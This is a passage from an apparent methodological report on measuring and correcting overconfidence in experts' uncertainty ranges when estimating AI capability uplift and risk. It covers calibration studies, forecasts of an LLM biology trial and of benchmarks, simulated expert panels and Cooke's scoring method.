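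People may also not take "90%" literally. They may hear it as "fairly sure" and give the range they would give in conversation. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes a 2005 study by Teigen and Jørgensen in which participants gave 90% ranges and then estimated that only about half of those ranges would contain the answer. In a similar study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people expected six out of ten of their 90% ranges to be right. Like the preference for informative answers, this habit would make people give ranges of about the same width whatever confidence the question specifies. Those ranges would be too narrow for 90%, about right for some lower figure and too wide below that. Budescu and Du found this pattern in 2007. People's 90% ranges were too narrow, their 70% ranges were about right and their 50% ranges were too wide.

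A loose reading of "90%" can't be the whole explanation, because McKenzie and colleagues spelled out what 90% meant, in numbers of expected misses, and still found a hit rate of about 40%. They also report that when people estimate their own hit rate, the estimate usually falls between their stated confidence and their actual hit rate. So people partly know that their ranges are too narrow, but still overestimate how often those ranges contain the true value. An analyst who has collected ten 90% ranges from an evaluator should therefore ask how many the evaluator expects to be right. An answer of six would reveal part of the problem without any test questions.

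Ranges that vary in width contain the true value less often, even if their average width is right. Suppose a person's ranges have the right width for 90% on average, but half are 50% too wide and half are 50% too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve, the wide ranges contain the true value 99% of the time and the narrow ones 59%, for an overall hit rate of 79%. Soll and Klayman (2004) found that such variation contributes to overconfidence, but that the main cause is ranges that are consistently too narrow. In the worst cases, people's ranges were only 40% as wide as they should have been.

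### How the wording of the question changes the hit rate

People don't have a fixed idea of their own uncertainty, so the way an analyst asks about it greatly affects their answers. Soll and Klayman compared asking for an 80% range directly with asking separately for a value that the answer was 90% likely to exceed and a value that it was 90% likely to stay below. Logically, the two methods should give the same results, but the ranges contained the true value 39% of the time with the direct question and 57% of the time with the separate ones.

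Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people draw on more varied evidence when they think about each end of a range separately, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020). Teigen and Jørgensen went further and asked one group only for low values and another only for high values. The two groups' combined answers gave a wider range than people gave when they supplied both ends. An analyst with enough evaluators could do the same, although each evaluator would then provide only one end of a range.

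Another method is to divide all possible values into intervals and ask for the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran found that ranges calculated from such answers contained the true value significantly more often than either 90% ranges or ranges from separate questions about the two ends. For the uplift in the running example, an evaluator might answer as follows (the numbers are invented).

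| Average uplift | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 5% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 20% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 30% |
| 2 to 3 | 25% |
| 3 to 5 | 12% |
| Above 5 | 8% |

The developer most needs to know the last row, because stronger safeguards become necessary at an uplift of 5. An evaluator who gives "1.2 to 3.0" never has to consider separately whether uplift could reach 5. The analyst's choice of intervals may influence the answers, but the method still did better when Haran varied the number of intervals and the values they covered.

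### The four-step format

Murray and colleagues asked their experts for a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contained the true value. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues introduced this four-step format in 2010, after research had shown that people are less overconfident when they choose the confidence for a range than when they fit a range to a given confidence. Because experts state different confidences, analysts rescale the ranges to a common level before comparing them. When rescaled to 80% confidence, the experts' ranges in the 2010 research contained the true value 68.1% of the time.

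About 68% of the ranges contained the answer, much better than the 39% for Soll and Klayman's direct question. The format may not explain all of the difference, because different people were answering different questions. About 32% of the ranges still missed the answer, 1.6 times the 20% implied by the experts' confidence.

Supporters of the format have also argued that experts who give a best guess first might cling to it and choose low and high values too close to it, while starting with the extremes should make them think about unusual cases. Mandel and colleagues tested this in three experiments with members of the public, who answered questions such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. Some gave their best guess first and others gave it last. The order made no difference to how well their confidence matched their hit rate, and had almost no effect on the accuracy of their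 best guesses.

In earlier experiments, Soll and Klayman also found that order didn't affect hit rates, but a 1991 study found that stating a best guess first made people less overconfident. An analyst can therefore choose whichever order evaluators find easier, but should keep the question about confidence because the rescaling depends on the answer.

### Bets, stretching and training

*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* (Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2022) compared several common methods for correcting people's ranges after their first answer, in two experiments with general knowledge questions. Asking some participants to consider hypothetical bets on their own estimates, and others to think of reasons why their first answers might be wrong, did little to reduce overconfidence. It worked better to multiply the width of the first range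 automatically and then ask participants to estimate the whole distribution again, starting from the wider range.

This is encouraging for anyone who plans to use a stretch factor, but people in the experiments could respond to the stretched range, whereas an evaluator whose range is multiplied later cannot. In a comment published with the statistician Andrew Gelman's post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jonathan Baron wrote that "no mathematical method of fixing it will work consistently", though some psychological methods might help a lot. The differences between question formats partly support him, because a factor that corrects ranges from a direct question would make ranges from the four-step format too wide. But this is a reason to measure hit rates for the format in use, as later sections do, rather than to leave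 narrow ranges alone.

Training can reduce overconfidence, but it may do so by making people less sure of everything. Kelly and Mandel tested a three-to-four-hour commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course gave them repeated tests with feedback and taught them to start with very wide ranges, to assume their answer was wrong and explain why, and to compare their estimates with bets at known odds. Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities and judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger.

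Across both tests, about 56% of the ranges contained the true population, and the share was significantly higher after the course than before. On the true-or-false statements, the analysts were right more often than they thought before the course, and afterwards they were even less confident but no more accurate. The analysts who improved most on one task were not the ones who improved most on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and did not teach them to recognise when they were likely to be wrong.

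Lower confidence is still an improvement for evaluators whose ranges are known to be too narrow. But if a developer trains its evaluators and then applies a stretch factor based on untrained people, it corrects their ranges twice and may make them too wide to be useful. The developer would need to test the evaluators again after the training.

Kelly and Mandel also found that, after the course, the analysts' ranges were slightly less likely to contain the population of a city they knew well than that of a less familiar one. They tended to give narrower ranges for familiar cities, perhaps narrower than their extra knowledge justified. The effect was small, but it was in the same direction as in the experiment with IT professionals.

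### People who forecast events

The best evidence that people can be realistic about their own knowledge comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years on 344 questions, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. On average, the forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only 3 percentage points. An hour of training halved this overconfidence over the following year, and it was 1 point among forecasters who had training and worked in teams.

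Those forecasters had advantages over evaluators. Their questions had clear answers that arrived within months, they could update their forecasts as news came in, and the organisers had designed the tournament to encourage accuracy. The political experts Philip Tetlock had studied earlier had few of these advantages and were persistently overconfident.

Even so, the tournament doesn't show that trained people would give good ranges, because the forecasters gave probabilities of events. Performance on the two tasks can differ widely even when the same people answer questions about the same subject. Across Kelly and Mandel's two tests, analysts' ranges contained the true value 34 percentage points less often than their stated confidence implied, but their true-or-false answers were right 12 points more often than their confidence implied. Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice also found a modest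 benefit from less than 30 minutes of training (*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*). Their participants were 153 business students forecasting college football games, so this study doesn't show that trained people would give good ranges either.

A developer can use the difference by asking evaluators for the probability of an event as well as a range for the uplift. For example, it could ask, "What is the probability that a trial with 400 people in each group would find an uplift above 5?" The evidence suggests that people answer such questions more realistically, but evaluators may not do as well as the tournament's volunteers, who had years of practice and feedback.

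### Whether a rational person could have a low hit rate

*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) argues that psychologists are too quick to infer that people are more confident than they ought to be when their hit rate is lower than their stated confidence. How confident someone ought to be depends on the evidence available to them, and good evidence can be misleading.

He gives the example of an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it 100 times. Before the draw, a rational person is 60% confident that any particular toss will land heads. But all the tosses will land the same way, so either 100% or 0% of these predictions will be correct. Either way, the person will look badly miscalibrated despite having made no mistake.

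The choice of questions can also make a test unfair. Dorst imagines taking a set of claims in which a person's confidence is reasonable and secretly removing the true ones. The person then looks overconfident because every remaining claim is false. Researchers don't do this deliberately, but they may prefer questions with surprising answers. Dorst accepts that the usual inference is sound in simple cases where the questions are random and unrelated. He argues that real studies often don't meet these conditions, and that we should expect even perfectly rational people to give ranges that look too tight.

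Dorst and Mandelkern's argument about informative answers offers another defence of narrow ranges. Readers objected that a preference for informative answers can't justify a narrow range when a researcher has explicitly asked for a 90% range. The reply was that experiments rarely give people a good reason to comply. Paying participants for each range that contains the true value would encourage absurdly wide ranges. Paying them for getting exactly nine out of ten right would reward someone who gave nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that was certain to miss.

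*True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) also provides evidence against the defence. It compared students with professional traders and investment bankers on realistic tasks, and reports patterns that are hard to reconcile with rationality and that random error can't explain. Some people were consistently more overconfident than others, which suggests a personal tendency rather than bad luck with the questions.

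The dispute about rationality matters little to someone who has to rely on an evaluator's range. If ranges like it contain the true value half the time, it has an even chance of missing, whether the evaluator was careless, unlucky or trying to be helpful. Even a reasonable estimate that misses can lead a developer to leave a dangerous model without safeguards, so the range needs widening in each case.

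Dorst's argument matters more for how an analyst measures the hit rate. If the analyst picks test questions because their answers are surprising, the evaluators' hit rate will be unfairly low and the stretch factor too large. A problem like the urn arises when an evaluator gives ranges for twenty steps of the same attack, all on the assumption that harmless laboratory exercises are a good proxy for the real work. Most of the ranges may contain the true value or most may miss it, depending on whether that assumption is right, so the analyst learns little more about the evaluator from twenty such ranges than from one. The test questions therefore have to be typical of the evaluator's field and as independent of one another as possible.

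### Stated confidence and hit rate compared

The table below lists the hit rates for ranges. The studies used different questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The two rows for Soll and Klayman directly compare formats, and the first four rows directly compare experts with novices. The figure for intelligence analysts is an average of the tests before and after training.

| Respondents | Question format | Stated confidence | Hit rate | Source |
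|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and IT professionals outside their field | Direct range, percentages | 90% | 41% | McKenzie and colleagues |
| The same people in their own field | Direct range, percentages | 90% | 44% | McKenzie and colleagues |
| Students and IT professionals outside their field | Direct range, quantities | 90% | 36% | McKenzie and colleagues |
| The same people in their own field | Direct range, quantities | 90% | 43% | McKenzie and colleagues |
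| Advertising, petroleum and money management professionals | Range for questions in their field | 90% or 95% | 40–60% | Review by McKenzie and colleagues |
| Currency forecasters and informed amateurs | Range for future exchange rates | 90% | 40–56% | Review by McKenzie and colleagues |
| Auditors, after detailed training | Several points of a distribution | 98% | 93% | Review by McKenzie and colleagues |
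| Participants in experiments | Direct range | 80% | 39% | Soll and Klayman |
| Participants in experiments | Low and high ends separately | 80% | 57% | Soll and Klayman |
| Experts | Four steps | 80%, after rescaling | 68.1% | Speirs-Bridge and colleagues |
| Intelligence analysts | Direct range for city populations | 90% | about 56% | Kelly and Mandel |

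## How well experts have estimated what AI adds

Experts who judge dangerous AI capabilities rarely find out whether they were right, but in 2025, 77 forecasters did. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how much AI helps people with biological work, ran a trial to see whether language models could give novices the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. Before anyone knew the result, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually from geopolitical tournaments) to predict it.

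### The laboratory trial and its forecasts

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the newest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no protocols or technical help from staff, and they had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory.

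The main measure was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and using human cells to produce a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Five of the 76 people without models (6.6%) completed all three, compared with four of the 77 with models (5.2%).

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares this with the forecasts. The table gives each group's median forecast and the success rates the trial's designers assumed when deciding how many people to recruit. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

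| | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 points | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

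Chance could explain the error for the internet group, because a group of 76 with a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven. But chance can't explain the error for the group with models. If the true rate were 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, it would happen less than once in 250.

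It is harder to say whether the forecasters were also wrong about the uplift ratio, because so few people succeeded in either group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the median forecasts. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, the three core ones plus a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA. They estimated that models raised success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The doubling that most forecasters expected was therefore probably too high, though the trial doesn't rule it out, and a fivefold uplift from those models is very unlikely.

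The choice of measure also changes who did best. The virologists were furthest from both success rates, yet their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, the closest of any group to the pooled estimate. This is only suggestive, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical virologist had in mind. The virologists seem to have greatly overestimated what novices can do in a laboratory but been fairly realistic about what a model adds. An analyst who wants to test evaluators on uplift has to ask about uplift directly, because accuracy on success rates may be a poor guide to accuracy on uplift. The superforecasters kept their lead in most resamplings of the data, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so it would be unwise to conclude from this trial that they are better judges than virologists.

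The designers' assumptions show where an overall estimate can go wrong. They expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports actual rates of 55%, 18% and 12%. The first estimate was nearly right and the other two were more than three times the actual rates, but a single range for the whole sequence would not have shown this. Even with the correct rates, multiplying them would have given 1.2%, far below the 6.6% who succeeded, because people who managed one task were more likely to manage the others.

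The forecasters gave quantiles, which are values they thought the result had a given probability of falling below, so their answers contain ranges as well as best guesses. Parry and colleagues scored the forecasters on 12 questions with a rule that rewards accurate and informative quantiles. They used the scores to rank the forecasters but didn't report a hit rate, which is the share of results that fell within the forecasters' ranges. The institute could calculate one from the answers it already holds. It would be more useful to a developer than the ranking, which doesn't show how far to widen anyone's range.

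### Whether the result still applies

The trial measured models from the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes for METR (2026) that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. He also thinks that trials may underestimate how much models can help people outside the trials, because many participants are slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40% of the group with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. His explanation is plausible but unproven, because participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

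*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, found substantial uplift on biosecurity-relevant tasks that need only a computer. Novices had up to 13 hours for the tasks. Those with models could match or exceed experts, although the models often did better still alone. An evaluator's range for "uplift in biology" that is right for computer tasks could therefore be badly wrong for laboratory work, and vice versa.

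After learning the result, Active Site's forecasters predicted what a repeat with newer models would find. Their median for the group with models was 7% in 2026, with quartiles of 6% and 7.5%, rising to 11% in 2030. The 2026 quartiles are so close that, in a group of 77, only one possible result (five successes) lies between them. If the true rate were exactly 7%, a trial would produce that result about 18% of the time, so treating the quartiles as a 50% range would be far too confident. The forecasters had overestimated the first result and may then have moved too close to it, treating it as the true success rate instead of one noisy sample.

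### Forecasts that were too low

Experts have made the opposite mistake about benchmarks, the standard sets of problems researchers use to compare AI models. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about a wide range of threats and technologies. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened.

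| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

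Here the superforecasters did worse than the experts, whereas in the laboratory trial they did better. One mistaken belief about how fast language models would improve could have produced all four results, so they count as closer to one large error than to four independent ones. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error, because the same participants greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 32 times the true figure, and the experts' was 60 times.

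Experts were still underestimating benchmark progress in late 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commenting on the post cautioned that this score was five problems out of 15, so each extra solution added nearly seven percentage points.

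People who expect fast progress have done better, at least on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, mostly junior people in the field who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2040. Their median forecast for a set of very difficult mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They forecast 88% on a software engineering benchmark, where the top score was 80.9%, and 62% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, where the top score was 82%. Some had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because they would attract scrutiny. An evaluator can therefore be right about what a model can do and still give a poor range for the score a company will report.

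The same forecasters gave only a 30% probability that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025, which it did. Many didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. In the same year, Active Site's forecasters made the opposite mistake about biological uplift. They expected models to help novices a good deal, but the trial found little sign of it.

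This is partly because they were predicting different things. Active Site counted people who finished a task in a laboratory. OpenAI rated its models without waiting for such evidence, and it strengthens safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger. A model can therefore reach a company's threshold in the same year that a trial finds no significant effect on novices.

These results suggest that experts underestimate what models score and overestimate how much difference they make in practice, but other forecasts don't fit this pattern. Hong and colleagues mention some support for the second half, since forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. However, Epoch AI's forecasters overestimated the software engineering score. They also underestimated the annualised revenue of three leading AI companies, which seems at least as practical a measure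 as laboratory work, expecting $16 billion when the figure turned out to be $30.4 billion.

 

An analyst who shifted every estimate of practical uplift downwards on the strength of one trial would be taking a real risk.

### When the range is in the wrong place

Stretching a range helps most when its centre is roughly right. Suppose a forecaster had put the success rate with models at 27% and given a range of 20% to 35% (the range is invented). Stretching that range by a factor of 2 gives 13% to 43%, and a factor of 3 gives 6% to 51%. Neither contains the actual rate of 5.2%, although the second covers almost half of all possible values. A range of the same width around a best guess of 12% would have run from 5% to 20% and contained the actual rate without any stretching.

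The superforecasters' error about the Mathematical Olympiad was less severe in this sense. They gave the outcome a 2.3% chance, and a 95% range leaves 2.5% on each side, so the outcome fell just outside the range and a slightly wider one would have included it. A hit rate counts both errors as misses. An analyst should therefore also record how far each range missed and on which side, because that information is needed to correct a biased centre.

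A developer may pay for safeguards too early if evaluators overestimate uplift, as most did in the laboratory trial. If they underestimate it, as forecasters did with benchmarks, a model may pass a capability threshold unnoticed.

### Disagreement about the risk of an epidemic

Experts' estimates of the probability of a catastrophe can be compared only with other people's estimates, because there is no result to check them against. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and more than half had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

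The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and the law required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The median expert did not expect models to match the virologists until after 2030, but models had already done so when the researchers ran the test.

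That miss matters because the respondents had said how much such capabilities would change their minds. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk is already well above 0.3%. Yet the median estimate among Active Site's forecasters, surveyed later about 2028, was also 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, and the 1.5% estimate assumed several capabilities together. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that experts react to a new capability as they said they would.

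Forecasters also disagreed widely around these medians. Among Active Site's forecasters, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less (one such outbreak in 20,000 years) and another quarter at 1% or more (one in a century). Choosing the best forecasters barely helps, because the quartiles among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately were 0.01% and 0.725%, still a factor of more than 70 apart. In the 2022 tournament, too, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks.

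After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together. The participants had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so it is unclear how much of this convergence came from the evidence rather than a wish not to stand out. The trial gave them evidence about novices' skills but not about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

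Their answers to hypothetical questions are more informative. When asked to suppose that a future trial found 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the forecasters raised their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded with models, a tenfold uplift, the estimate rose to 1.3%. These figures roughly fit the assumption that 0.2 percentage points of the risk are unrelated to novices and the other 0.1 grows in proportion to their success, which would give 0.7% and 1.2%. Some of the risk plausibly stays fixed because the definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, and because skilled attackers need less help. A developer who assumed that a fivefold uplift for novices means five times the total risk would arrive at about twice these forecasters' estimate.

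### What agreement between experts can show

SaferAI's study of cybersecurity experts also had no true values to compare with, so its researchers looked for a substitute. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. The scenario was a criminal group attacking small companies with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The experts estimated how the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage would change as models became able to solve harder benchmark tasks. There were ten such factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert gave up to 50 estimates per round, each in the four-step format. After the first round, superforecasters led an online discussion, and the experts answered again.

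*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports, for each expert, the correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The reasoning is that someone who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues ought to be less sure, and so should give a wider range. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as the distance grew, and 0 would mean there was no relationship. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

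These scores measure how experts respond to disagreement, not whether their estimates are right. Suppose eight experts estimate an uplift of about 2 and a ninth estimates 6, with a range of 5 to 7. The ninth expert's score falls because the range is narrow and far from the average. If the true uplift is 6, only the ninth expert's range contains it, yet the other eight could still earn high scores. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value.

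Scale could also distort the measure. Experts' ranges for a ransom in dollars are much wider than their ranges for a probability, and their best guesses are further apart. Unless the analyst first puts such answers on a common scale, an expert could get a high correlation just by answering both kinds of question. A low score is still a reason to ask an expert follow-up questions, but an analyst shouldn't convert it into a stretch factor.

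Reading the individual answers was at least as useful. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The researchers could spot both problems without knowing any true values, and widening the ranges would not have been the right response to either.

### Panels of simulated experts

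Because 50 estimates per scenario took so much of the experts' time, SaferAI also tried simulating experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five security specialists and asking it to answer as each of them. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans sometimes expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and the width of their ranges was less consistently related to how far their estimates were from the group's.

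Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested such panels on questions with known answers. (In Delphi methods, such as SaferAI's, panelists answer a second time after feedback from the group.) They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

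The panellists were accurate on average, but their ranges were much less reliable. Depending on the benchmark, the ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases. The panellists gave plausible low and high values without stating how confident they were, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident they were, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. But the lowest figure is about as poor as the hit rates of the students and IT professionals described earlier.

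Much of the apparent variety in such a panel is superficial. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware questions, the estimates of simulated specialists running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after they saw a summary of the group's answers. The same specialist's estimates differed by 4.8 points between models, and the summary hardly changed this. Five simulated specialists on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between models.

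The disagreement between the two models' panels can be very large. For the most capable AI in the scenario, the human experts' median estimate of the number of attackers was 30, up from a baseline of 10. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimate was 27, and the Opus panel's was 175. Someone who consulted only one of the models could not have detected this gap from the spread within its panel.

On one question, a second round of estimates moved a simulated expert away from the correct answer. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay lose $550,000 on average. SaferAI wanted the average among those who pay, but the wording was ambiguous, and in each panel four of the five simulated experts started from about $165,000, the average across all victims. One Opus panellist read the question as intended and answered $575,000, but cut its estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was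 an outlier. The panel looked more certain as a result, and the same thing could happen just as easily among people. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the panellists started within 6% of $550,000.

Better models may narrow some of these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* estimates that the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters, although the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and a statistical extrapolation from them. As with the human forecasters in the previous section, being good at giving probabilities for events doesn't guarantee good ranges. For now, simulated panels are probably most useful for testing questions before real experts see them. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware questions with GPT-5.1 for about $11, and the ambiguity they found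 would have been much more expensive to discover after two rounds with nine specialists.

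## Testing evaluators on questions with known answers: Cooke's method

Evaluators rarely learn whether a range they gave for dangerous uplift was right, so an analyst has to test how good their ranges are by asking them about something else. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this in the late 1980s. Governments and companies have since used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets.

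Each expert answers two kinds of question in the same format. Target questions are about the quantities that matter for the decision, which nobody can look up. Test questions come from the same field, but the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, and the experts do not. The analyst scores the experts on the test questions, then gives the better scorers more weight when combining the answers to the target questions (performance weighting).

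### Scoring the percentiles

The evaluator gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question. An evaluator who answers 1.2, 1.9 and 3.0 for an uplift sees a 5% chance that the true value is below 1.2, an even chance that it is below 1.9, and a 5% chance that it is above 3.0. The outer values form a 90% range. The three values divide the scale into four bins, and if the evaluator's probabilities are right, the bins will contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions.

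Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how the analyst compares these expected shares with what happened. If there are N test questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell into the four bins, the test statistic is

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

An empty bin adds nothing to T. T is zero when the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose percentiles were exactly right would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A higher probability means a better score.

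If evaluator A answers ten test questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers fall in the four bins, then T = 20 × [0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2], which is about 0.89, and the statistical accuracy is 0.83. For evaluator B the counts are 2, 3, 2 and 3, so only five of the ten ranges contain the true answer. T is about 10.6 and the statistical accuracy is 0.014, which means a perfectly calibrated evaluator would do that badly about one time in seventy.

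A's score is the highest possible on ten questions, because a score of 1 would require half an answer to fall into each outer bin. Reaching 1 takes at least 20 questions. The table shows the scores for some other results.

| True answers in the four bins | Hits out of 10 | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 0, 5, 4, 1 | 9 | 0.68 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 7 | 0.31 |
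| 0, 3, 4, 3 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 0.014 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.002 |

The two experts with seven hits have very different scores because one missed on both sides and the other always guessed too low. This difference matters because widening a range does little good if the range is in the wrong place. But the score can also drop for reasons that hardly matter. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions. For four of the questions, one expert's 50th percentile was also exactly the right answer. By convention an exact match counts in the lower bin, so this expert's score fell from 0.83 to 0.39.

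Hemming, Hanea and colleagues point out in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020) that an expert can have a nearly perfect hit rate for 90% ranges and still score below 0.05 on statistical accuracy. Statistical accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for the hit rate. An analyst who needs the hit rate should count the hits, which requires no extra questions.

### How much ten questions can reveal

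Analysts often treat 0.05 as the lowest acceptable score. On ten questions, an expert whose percentiles are exactly right scores below 0.05 only about 3% of the time, but many overconfident experts also pass. If an evaluator's 90% ranges contain the true value 60% of the time in the long run, with misses equally likely on either side, the evaluator has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05. If the ranges contain it only 50% of the time, the chance is still about 25%.

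Counting hits doesn't solve this problem, because there are still too few questions. Five hits out of ten questions give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the true hit rate.

Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten test questions reveal only large differences between experts. He defends ten as a compromise, because more questions burden the experts and the differences within a panel are usually large. Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15 test questions if there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts can spare a day. They also warn against reading much into the difference between two respectable scores. In Hemming and colleagues' study with 13 questions, the best possible score was 0.93, and one extra miss reduced it to 0.53.

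### Information, weights and the combined distribution

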